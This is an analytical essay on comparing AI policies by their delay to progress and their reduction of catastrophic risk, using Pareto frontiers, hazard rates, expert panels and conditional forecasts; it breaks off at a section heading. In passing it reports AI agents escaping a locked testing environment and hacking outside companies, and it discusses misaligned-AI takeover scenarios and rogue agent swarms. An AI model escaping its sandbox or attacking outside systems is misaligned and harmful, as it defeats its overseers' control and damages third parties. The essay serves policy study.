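# Comparing AI policies by their effects on innovation and catastrophic risk

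## What does it mean to trade AI progress against catastrophic risk?

Faster progress in artificial intelligence could bring new medicines, cheaper goods and economic growth. It could also bring systems that people misuse to kill on a large scale, or that escape human control. Almost any AI policy affects both the benefits and the risks. For example, a law that makes developers test a model before release may delay the model by some weeks, but it may also catch a dangerous one. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. Most real policies only slow some things a little and make some things a little safer, so a government needs a way to compare them.

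"Progress" can mean either capability progress or diffusion. Capability progress is improvement in what the most advanced AI systems can do. People in the field call these systems, and the companies that build them, the frontier. Diffusion is the spread of existing capabilities into the economy, science and daily life. A hospital that adopts a two-year-old model adds to diffusion but not to capability progress.

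More people could use AI even as the best AI improves more slowly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies shift computing power from research on stronger models to other uses. In their example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. This works only up to a point, because customers also benefit from better models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) therefore counts the delay of those models as a loss to customers.

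Catastrophic risk is the probability of very large harm from AI, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control. It includes existential risk, which is the probability of extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

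The comparison became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI research might soon be automated. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing that research.

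### Two axes

The simplest way to compare policies is to plot them on a graph, with months of delay on the horizontal axis and the probability of catastrophe on the vertical axis. Policies closer to the bottom left are better. Both axes need some care before anyone can use them.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers build AIs that exceed a chosen level of capability. Delay is therefore measured for each capability level, and a policy can delay some levels more than others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares each level's arrival date with its date at full speed and takes the largest gap. If a policy holds up the early models by ten months and then lets developers catch up, this measure gives a delay of ten months, even though the last model arrives on time. The temporary delay matters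 because a rival could take the lead before the developers catch up.

The probability also needs an end point. A fair comparison follows every policy through the same dangerous stretch of development. If an analyst counts only catastrophes before 2030, a policy that pushes dangerous systems into 2031 will look successful even if it only delays the danger by a year. Gan uses the stretch from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends there, so someone who doubts this would want to count for longer.

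Using the vertical axis also assumes that policy can change the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a follow-up essay on slowing AI. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do.

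### Six invented policies

The figures in this table are made up to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates of any real law.

| Policy | Delay (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 20% |
| Reporting rule | 0.5 | 19% |
| Pre-release testing | 3 | 15% |
| Narrow licence | 8 | 13% |
| Clumsy licence | 9 | 16% |
| Pause | 12 | 10% |

A narrow licensing requirement might cover only the few largest models, while a clumsy one might impose heavy paperwork on thousands of harmless systems even as its inspectors miss the dangerous ones.

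The clumsy licence cuts the risk by four percentage points compared with full speed. But pre-release testing leaves a lower risk (15% against 16%) and delays progress by six months less, and the narrow licence also beats the clumsy one on both counts. Economists call a policy dominated when some alternative is at least as good on both progress and risk and better on one. Nobody who cares only about these two things should pick the clumsy licence. This holds however much they value a month of progress, as long as they accept the figures in the table.

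The other five policies make up the Pareto frontier, the set of available policies that no other available policy dominates. This is unrelated to the frontier of AI capability. Health economists use a similar idea to compare treatments by cost and benefit. *The efficiency frontier approach to economic evaluation of health-care interventions* explains that the line through the undominated options guides a decision about what to pay for a treatment but does not settle it, because other considerations may be relevant.

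Replacing the clumsy licence with testing reaches the Pareto frontier without giving up any safety or progress. Replacing testing with a pause moves along the frontier, where each point of safety gained delays progress by some number of months. Many arguments about whether safety and innovation conflict fail to distinguish these two moves. When Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, their claim is about the first kind. Even if they are right, policymakers could still face a painful choice between safety and progress once the easy gains run out.

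A better safety technique can lower the risk of every policy at once. If new methods cut each probability in the table by a quarter, testing would leave a risk of 11.25% instead of 15%, for the same three-month delay. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Safety progress shifts the Pareto frontier, while restraint moves a society along it. In practice the two are linked, since one main reason for restraint is to give safety research time to work.

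### What a month buys

The exchange rate is the risk reduction gained per unit of progress given up, measured here in percentage points per month. Moving from full speed to the reporting rule reduces risk by one point and gives up half a month of progress, a rate of 2 points per month. Moving from the reporting rule to testing reduces risk by four more points for another two and a half months, a rate of 1.6. The rate falls to 0.4 between testing and the narrow licence (two points for five months), then rises to 0.75 between the narrow licence and the pause (three points for four months).

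Suppose someone demands at least 1 point of risk reduction for each month of delay. One way to find the policy they would choose is to add 1 point to each policy's risk for every month of delay, then look for the lowest total. The table does this for two exchange rates between risk and delay.

| Policy | Total at 1 point per month | Total at 0.5 point per month |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20 | 20 |
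| Reporting rule | 19.5 | 19.25 |
| Pre-release testing | **18** | 16.5 |
| Narrow licence | 21 | 17 |
| Clumsy licence | 25 | 20.5 |
| Pause | 22 | **16** |

Someone who demands 1 point picks testing, while someone who demands only half a point picks the pause, even if they agree on every number in the first table.

The second person could wrongly stop at testing if they compare each policy only with the next one on the list. Moving from testing to the narrow licence gains only 0.4 points per month, and they want at least 0.5. But moving straight from testing to the pause gains five points in exchange for nine months, or about 0.56 per month, which meets their requirement.

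Someone who trades risk against delay at a fixed rate would never choose the narrow licence. To prefer it to testing, they must be willing to accept a month of delay for a risk reduction of 0.4 point or less. To prefer it to the pause, they must require at least 0.75 point per month, since otherwise the pause's extra four months of delay would also be worthwhile. No rate meets both conditions. Yet no policy in the table dominates the narrow licence, because every policy with a lower risk takes longer and every faster policy is riskier.

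On the graph, a straight line from testing to the pause is at 12.2% at eight months, and the narrow licence is above it at 13%. Health economists call this extended dominance, where a mixture of two options beats a third that neither beats alone. YHEC's *Cost-effectiveness frontier* (2016) describes a frontier of the options that are cost-effective at some threshold. A frontier drawn that way would exclude the narrow licence, which is on the Pareto frontier.

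Should a government reject that option? In medicine the mixture is possible because a hospital can give one treatment to some patients and another to the rest, though this raises an ethical problem. *Cost-effectiveness analysis, extended dominance, and ethics* proposes a "coefficient of inequity", the smallest share of the population that would get inferior care if a mixture replaced the excluded option. With AI it's hard to see what the mixture would be. A country can't put four ninths of its catastrophic risk under one law and five ninths under another. It could choose between testing and the pause by a weighted lottery, which would give an average delay of eight months and an average risk of 12.2%, but few governments would want to defend a random choice to voters. A shorter pause might do better, but it would be a new policy, and somebody would have to estimate its risk first.

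Extended dominance also assumes a fixed rate of exchange between delay and risk. Suppose a country leads its nearest rival by nine months and won't give up the lead. That rules out the pause, so a person who demands 0.3 point per month picks the narrow licence. The same can happen when each extra month of delay does more harm than the last. Real preferences about delay may well follow one of these patterns, so extended dominance is a weak reason to reject a policy, while ordinary dominance is a strong one.

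The amount of progress given up for a given gain in safety can also change over time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two of work on making AI systems behave as intended could now greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, a month of delay reduces risk far more in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

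### Hazard rates

The table gives each policy a single probability. Formal models usually build that probability from a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, written H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then

1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

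or about 11%. It comes out a little below 12% because a catastrophe in June can only happen if there wasn't one between January and May.

The correction hardly matters unless the risk is large. For example, a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, so a safety measure that halved each month's hazard would lower the probability to 50%, not 37.5%.

Whether slowing AI progress helps depends on where the risk comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example, since the chance of being hit grows the longer humanity goes without a defence. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as creating the first superintelligent AI, and doesn't grow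 with the time the transition takes.

For AI policy, state risk is the risk that builds up with the time spent at a given capability level. A deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. Step risk is the risk of advancing to a higher level, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. The total is the sum

H = (state hazard per month × months at each level, added up over levels) + (step hazard of each advance, added up over advances).

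Speed appears only in the first bracket. In another invented case, developers pass through four levels and spend three months at each. The state hazard is 0.005 a month and each advance adds 0.03. Twelve months of state hazard come to 0.06 and four advances come to 0.12, so H is 0.18 and the probability of catastrophe is about 16%. If developers take twice as long and do nothing useful with the extra time, the state part doubles to 0.12 and the step part stays at 0.12, so the delay alone raises the probability to about 21%.

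Delay helps when people use it to make the later stages safer. If the extra year of safety research halved every hazard in the slow version, H would fall from 0.24 to 0.12, and the probability to 11%. In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales down both kinds of hazard for every later AI model.

The effect of a pause also depends on when it happens. In Gan's main scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed rises about 250-fold over 18 months. A year's pause at the start therefore adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, while the knowledge gained during it cuts the cumulative hazard afterwards from 1.39 to 0.49. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. Gan took both percentages from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and set the productivity of safety research to fit them, so the calculation shows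 what those judgments imply but doesn't provide separate evidence for them.

State risk can also make faster progress safer. If the world already has dangerous technology, stagnation is risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is then typically positive and may easily be high, since growth brings protective technology sooner and makes society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off. On the graph, full speed would dominate some of the slower policies.

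It is less clear how far this result applies to AI. Their model treats technology as one thing that moves faster or slower, as Gan points out, whereas an AI policy can slow capability research and speed up safety research. But the result does raise a choice about the vertical axis, which could count all catastrophes or only those caused by AI. Delaying advanced AI leaves more time for asteroids, engineered pandemics and other non-AI dangers to cause a catastrophe that AI might have helped prevent. An analyst who plots only AI catastrophes will leave out that added risk.

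### What two axes leave out

A point on the graph doesn't show who bears the effects. A month's delay to a cure falls hardest on the people who die in that month. Amodei writes of losing his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Extinction risk falls on everyone alive, including people who never used AI or had any say in it, and on whoever would have come after them. *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration* observes that AI companies collect much of the gain from speed without compensating others for the danger they impose on them. So a policy can look good for the world and bad for the company that has to follow it, or the other way round.

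The vertical axis leaves out many harms. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it might still fall short of mass death or a permanent loss of control. He also worries about economic disruption. A policy that did little to prevent extinction could still be worth having if it reduced harms like these. An analyst could add a third axis for them, but the graph would be much harder to read.

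The size of the risk is also very uncertain. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75%, Gan cites a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give a rough idea of how much estimates vary.

Some conclusions depend less than others on the exact risk estimates. Suppose every risk in the invented table is a quarter of the number shown, so that full speed carries a 5% risk. The clumsy licence is still dominated, and the Pareto frontier holds the same five policies. But each month of delay now reduces risk by only a quarter as much. The person who requires a reduction of 1 point per month of delay switches from testing to full speed. The person who requires half a point, and previously wanted a year's pause, now finds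 full speed and the reporting rule equally good and prefers both to anything slower.

Errors about a single policy matter in a different way, because they can change which policies dominate others. If testing left a 17% risk instead of 15%, it would no longer dominate the clumsy licence, though the narrow licence still would. If the narrow licence also left a 17% risk, the clumsy licence, which everyone had agreed to reject, would be back on the Pareto frontier.

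## How can anyone tell how much a policy lowers the risk?

Every figure on the vertical axis rests on judgment. A road-safety researcher can measure the effect of a speed limit by counting crashes before and after, but there are no AI catastrophes to count. An analyst can ask people for a figure directly or build it from smaller judgments that are easier to check.

### Asking a panel

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they read each other's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous expert to sway the rest, and the later rounds clear up disagreements caused only by different readings of a question.

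Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar used this method at the research organisation RAND for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). In January and February 2025, they questioned 24 US-based experts in three rounds about 11 categories of legal and policy measure. The panel found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts judged most categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and they grew more doubtful about feasibility over the three rounds.

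These ratings of feasibility and desirability can't show that voluntary standards reduce risk more than mandatory ones. Feasibility concerns whether a measure could happen, and the panel thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the next five to ten years. Desirability can include cost, fairness and distrust of government as well as safety. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the risk by five percentage points but have a one in ten chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by one point and are almost certain to happen. A campaigner with limited time might sensibly work on the voluntary standards, because their expected cut is about one point, compared with half a point for the audits. A legislator who already has the votes for either should compare the full five-point cut with the one-point cut, and the graph needs those same figures.

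A larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), came closer. It recruited 272 international experts in late 2025 and covered 24 AI risks. For the risks within their expertise, experts spread probabilities over five levels of harm for the period to 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the panel's average probability of the worst level of harm for four of the risks.

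| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% |

So the experts expected fairly ordinary efforts to remove something like half of the danger. That is a big effect, but it's hard to say which policies would produce it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have been thinking of mandatory testing and another of a treaty. The table is therefore better evidence that experts think policy matters than evidence for any particular policy.

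Adding up the rows also wouldn't give a valid single figure for the vertical axis, because an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon could fall under both of the first two, and one catastrophe may make another more likely. The panel didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. The study's 95% confidence interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely it measured the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside that range.

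### Conditional forecasts

A better question names the policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because forecasts rarely show how decisions affect outcomes, and recommends conditional questions as a remedy. For a licensing law, a forecaster would give two probabilities and subtract:

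P(catastrophe | law) − P(catastrophe | no law).

The vertical bar means "given that". An answer of −5 points doesn't necessarily mean that the law lowers the risk by five points.

That would be right only if the law's passage gave no other evidence about the risk. But governments are more likely to pass strict AI laws when they're afraid, and their fear may be justified. In this invented example, AI development is equally likely to turn out alarming or reassuring.

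| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk without the law | 30% | 6% |
| Risk with the law | 20% | 4% |

The law cuts the risk by ten points in the alarming case and two points in the reassuring one, so on average it lowers the risk by six points. Now suppose a forecaster knows every number in the table but doesn't know which case is real. If the law passes, the case is alarming with probability 80%, and the forecaster should say

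0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 4% = 16.8%.

If the law doesn't pass, the case is probably reassuring, and the answer is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 6% = 10.8%.

The difference is plus six points, so a law that lowers the risk by six points appears to raise it by the same amount, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

Statisticians call this confounding, and it is why people in hospital die more often than people at home. It has caused a long argument about futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using betting markets on their results. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* bases its objection on the difference between seeing and doing. If P(A | B) is 0.9, someone who observes B should expect A with 90% probability, but that isn't necessarily the probability of A if they bring B about. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both who wins a US presidential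 election and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. A market would then link Hillary Clinton's election to nuclear war for reasons unrelated to what she would do in office. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by dynomight, points out that these markets are only supposed to provide conditional probabilities, and that they do provide them.

The problem disappears if the forecasters already know everything that influences the government's decision, because then they learn nothing from the law's passage. That is unlikely when some of the evidence is secret. Another option is to choose the policy at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses markets whose forecasts determine the decision. In those markets, the usual rule of picking the option with the best forecast also doesn't always reward honest forecasts. Nobody ever finds out what the rejected options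 would have done, so a trader can misreport them without losing money. A partly random rule can reward honesty because every option has some chance of being tested, and the rule can still heavily favour the option that looks best. For frontier AI, this would mean sometimes enacting the policy forecast to be the most dangerous. And if the question is about extinction, traders who correctly predict it won't be alive to be paid.

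A more practical remedy is to ask forecasters to assume the same level of danger with and without the policy. In the invented example, a forecaster who answers separately for the alarming case gives 20% with the law and 30% without it, and the 10-point difference is the law's true effect in that case. The Forecasting Research Institute asked questions of this kind in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

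The median expert put that chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They then kept that assumption but also supposed that AI companies had to keep frontier models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and that companies making synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%.

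The package therefore removes 0.85 points of yearly risk, about nine tenths of what the AI capability had added. Both figures assume the same capability, so the gap can't come from a difference in how dangerous AI had become. This makes the comparison some of the best evidence available on what an AI safety policy would do, though it covers one route to catastrophe and consists of opinions. The 0.4% is also an estimate for the whole package, so someone who favors DNA screening but wants to keep open models can't use it to work out the effect of screening alone.

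A good conditional forecast can stay useful even after the forecaster's expectations turn out to be wrong. In the survey, the experts put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, which most of them didn't expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, so the 0.3% baseline was out of date almost at once and the 1.5% forecast became the relevant one.

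In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes building such forecasts into the law. An agency would develop AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. The systems would estimate, for example, the probability of a biological disaster given deployment, over periods from one month to a year, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. Confounding could work in the opposite direction here. If companies mostly deploy models they have found to be safe, then deployment is evidence of safety, and the forecast will understate the risk of releasing a model that had failed its tests. Regulators would need to ask about releasing the specific model in its present state.

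### Building the figure from parts

An analyst can list the steps that lead to a catastrophe and estimate each one, instead of asking directly for the final probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, at roughly 1.4 million deaths per additional epidemic.

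A policy changes a particular step in the calculation. Suppose DNA screening would stop 60% of the orders that capable attackers place, but a quarter of the attackers it stops would find another supplier. Screening then prevents 45% of the attacks, and the 1.0% falls to 0.55%. I made up the 60% and the quarter, but researchers could test the 60% by placing suspicious orders and counting how many get through, which is a more direct test than anyone could run on the claim that the law cuts catastrophic risk by 45%.

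The method covers only the routes somebody thought to include. It also works best where there are past cases to start from, and there have been bioterrorists but no AI takeovers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, reviewed the report and gave similar medians. That is mildly reassuring, although reviewers who have just read an estimate may drift towards it.

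### Comparing whole scenarios

For loss of control, analysts often compare entire courses of events. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, sets out four:

- **Plan A:** the United States, China and others agree to slow AI development, and check that everyone complies.
- **Plan B:** without a strong agreement, the US government helps build a lead of at least a year, then spends that lead on making AI safe.
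- **Plan C:** companies race with little government involvement, but those in front are somewhat concerned about safety and try to save time for it.
- **Plan D:** companies race, and the leader isn't concerned, though a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh thinks Plan A is much safer than Plan B, and Plan B safer than the other two. Marsh describes takeover by AI or by humans as "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, which presumably means at most half as likely. Marsh supports the ranking by arguing, for instance, that it's unclear how a country would get out of a Plan B race and that China might escalate towards war if it saw the United States pulling ahead. But the factor of two is Marsh's judgment rather than a calculated estimate.

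To estimate a policy's effect, we need to know how much it changes the likelihood of each plan, as well as the risk under each one. Plans C and D differ mainly in how much the leading company cares about safety, which no law can simply mandate. But a law can make one plan more likely than another. Marsh recommends a registry of AI chips, partly because it would help countries verify an agreement. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk is 40% under Plan D and 10% under Plan A, and a registry makes D five percentage points less likely and A five points more likely. The registry would then lower the overall risk by 5% of the 30-point difference, or 1.5 percentage points. The five-point shift is hard to estimate because it depends on a forecast about diplomacy, which an expert on AI safety may have no special skill at making.

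### The forecasters' record

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

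Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But forecasters were 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but Todd finds that they were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A catastrophe requires both dangerous capabilities and a chain of events in the world, and the forecasting record gives much less reason to think that people underestimate the second part. The record therefore doesn't by itself mean that everyone should raise their estimates of catastrophe, but it is a reason to distrust any estimate that depends on dangerous capabilities arriving late, as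 the biosecurity experts' baseline did.

People are also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked respondents for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

Forecasters of AI progress can learn from their errors. Todd had given too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, corrected this by the end of 2025, and forecast more accurately afterwards. Forecasters of catastrophe get almost no such feedback. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. Five years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 95% in the first case and 59% in the second, so after five such years this person should raise the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 62%. If the danger rises as AI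 improves, those years are even weaker evidence about later ones. And whether or not a catastrophe happens, no one can observe what would have happened under a different law.

Researchers can score forecasts of smaller events, such as how many dangerous DNA orders get past a new screening rule or how often users break through a model's safeguards. Forecasters who are consistently accurate about these events deserve more trust when they estimate a policy's effect on catastrophic risk, though nobody knows how much more trust.

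### Exchange rates ten times apart

Suppose a testing law delays progress by three months, and two forecasters agree that it would remove two fifths of the risk. The first thinks the law would cut the risk from 25% to 15%, or 3.3 percentage points per month of delay. The second thinks it would cut the risk from 2.5% to 1.5%, or 0.33 points per month. A government that requires at least one point per month would pass the law based on the first forecast but reject it based on the second.

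Some gaps of this kind come from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. They note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, about sixty times the top of that range, but one person could hold both views without contradiction.

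Two people who agree about the danger can also arrive at rates that differ tenfold. If both start at 25%, but the first thinks testing would lower the risk to 15% and the second only to 24%, the rates are again 3.3 and 0.33. This disagreement is easier to investigate because it concerns how well the tests work. Developers could train dangerous behaviour into some models, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how many the testers catch. A high count wouldn't prove that testing removes two fifths of the risk, since real dangers may be subtler than planted ones and a company might release a model despite the warning. But if the testers missed nearly all the altered models, the first forecaster would have to explain why they still expected testing to lower the risk by ten points.

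## How is a policy's cost to innovation measured?

The exchange rate also depends on how much a policy holds back progress. One measure is months of delay, which seems easier to estimate than catastrophic risk because companies announce their new models and anyone can count the days. But there are other measures, and how much a rule appears to hold back progress can depend on which one is used.

| Measure | What an analyst counts | Main weakness |
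|---|---|---|
| Months of delay | How much later AI reaches a chosen level of capability | Nobody can observe when AI would have got there without the policy |
| Index points | How far the best model's test scores fall below the trend | A point has no fixed value to users |
| Compute diverted | Computing power moved away from research on stronger models | Halving the computing power may not halve progress |
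| Services lost | What the missing AI services would have been worth to customers | It leaves out benefits to people who aren't customers |
| Compliance spending | Staff, auditors and paperwork | It ignores time |
| Forgone growth or medical progress | Lower incomes and later cures | It needs a forecast of what AI would have achieved |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some costs twice. If a hospital waits three months for a better model, its loss counts both as services lost, which is the measure Gan uses, and as part of the medical progress forgone.

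Compliance spending is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, and a testing rule costs it $20 million in staff and computing power, or 0.2% of that budget. If progress depended only on spending, the rule would set the company back by less than a day a year. But if the rule also keeps a finished model off the market for three months, customers lose three months of use, which the $20 million doesn't include.

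Compute is closer to what drives capability progress, but it is uncertain how much a given cut in compute would slow that progress. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research would lose about 70% of its computing power. Progress would probably slow by less than 70%, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

The delay a policy causes can stay the same or grow over time. If a rule holds every finished model for three months while developers keep working, the public gets each model three months late, in both the first year and the tenth. If a rule instead slows research by 5%, the delay is about two and a half weeks after one year and six months after ten. An evaluation covering only the first year or two would find a shorter delay under the second rule.

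### Three months in index points

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests of AI into one number. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's trend data. A three-month delay therefore costs

14 × 3/12 = 3.5 points.

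For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 seven weeks later. The loss from the delay is slightly larger than this 3.1-point gap.

The conversion is rough, first because the trend keeps changing. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that scores had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. Using 15 instead of 14 would barely change the estimate, but the latest scores could change it substantially. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, above the earlier trend. If scores kept rising at that pace, about 11.5 points in five months, a three-month delay would set them back about 7 points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the estimate of 3.5 points could easily be half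 the true figure.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is too wide for anyone to confirm from one model's score that a law had lowered it by 3.5 points. Old scores can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new models and tests.

A point on the index is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI designed the scale so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. When it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a 3.5-point gain corresponds to tasks about 60% longer.

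A model that can do longer tasks may still be no more useful to an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two with the highest index scores, real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. An employer with a similar standard might lose very little from a 3.5-point delay while every model falls short, but a great deal once a model is about to meet the standard.

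### Slowing capability or slowing diffusion

A law can slow the development of stronger AI models without slowing the adoption of existing ones, or vice versa. If every hospital had to file a long risk assessment before using an AI system, hospitals would adopt AI more slowly while developers kept training new models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a long-running debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of use-based rules argue that these leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model-based rules argue that only a few developers have to do the paperwork and everyone else can use AI freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use-based rules spare developers, because compliance costs put customers off. A developer with fewer customers has less money for its next model, so slower adoption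 can eventually slow capability progress.

The burden a model-based rule places on innovation can also change without anyone amending the rule. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was aimed at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed such a threshold. The bill's sponsors tried to fix this by adding a second condition, that the training had to cost at least $100 million. Yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to large AI developers as companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

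Regulation can also affect diffusion by changing how openly a company releases its models. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between two companies. The first chooses how open to make its general-purpose model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pays a penalty if the model is less open than the regulator requires. The second adapts the model for a particular job, which is cheaper if the model is more open. But openness makes it harder for the first company to charge for access, so companies with strong models generally prefer to keep them closed. A penalty large enough to get a company to open a weak model may therefore be too small to get a company to open a strong one. This result is purely theoretical, so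 it can show whether a rule might increase or reduce diffusion but not by how much.

### French companies with 49 employees

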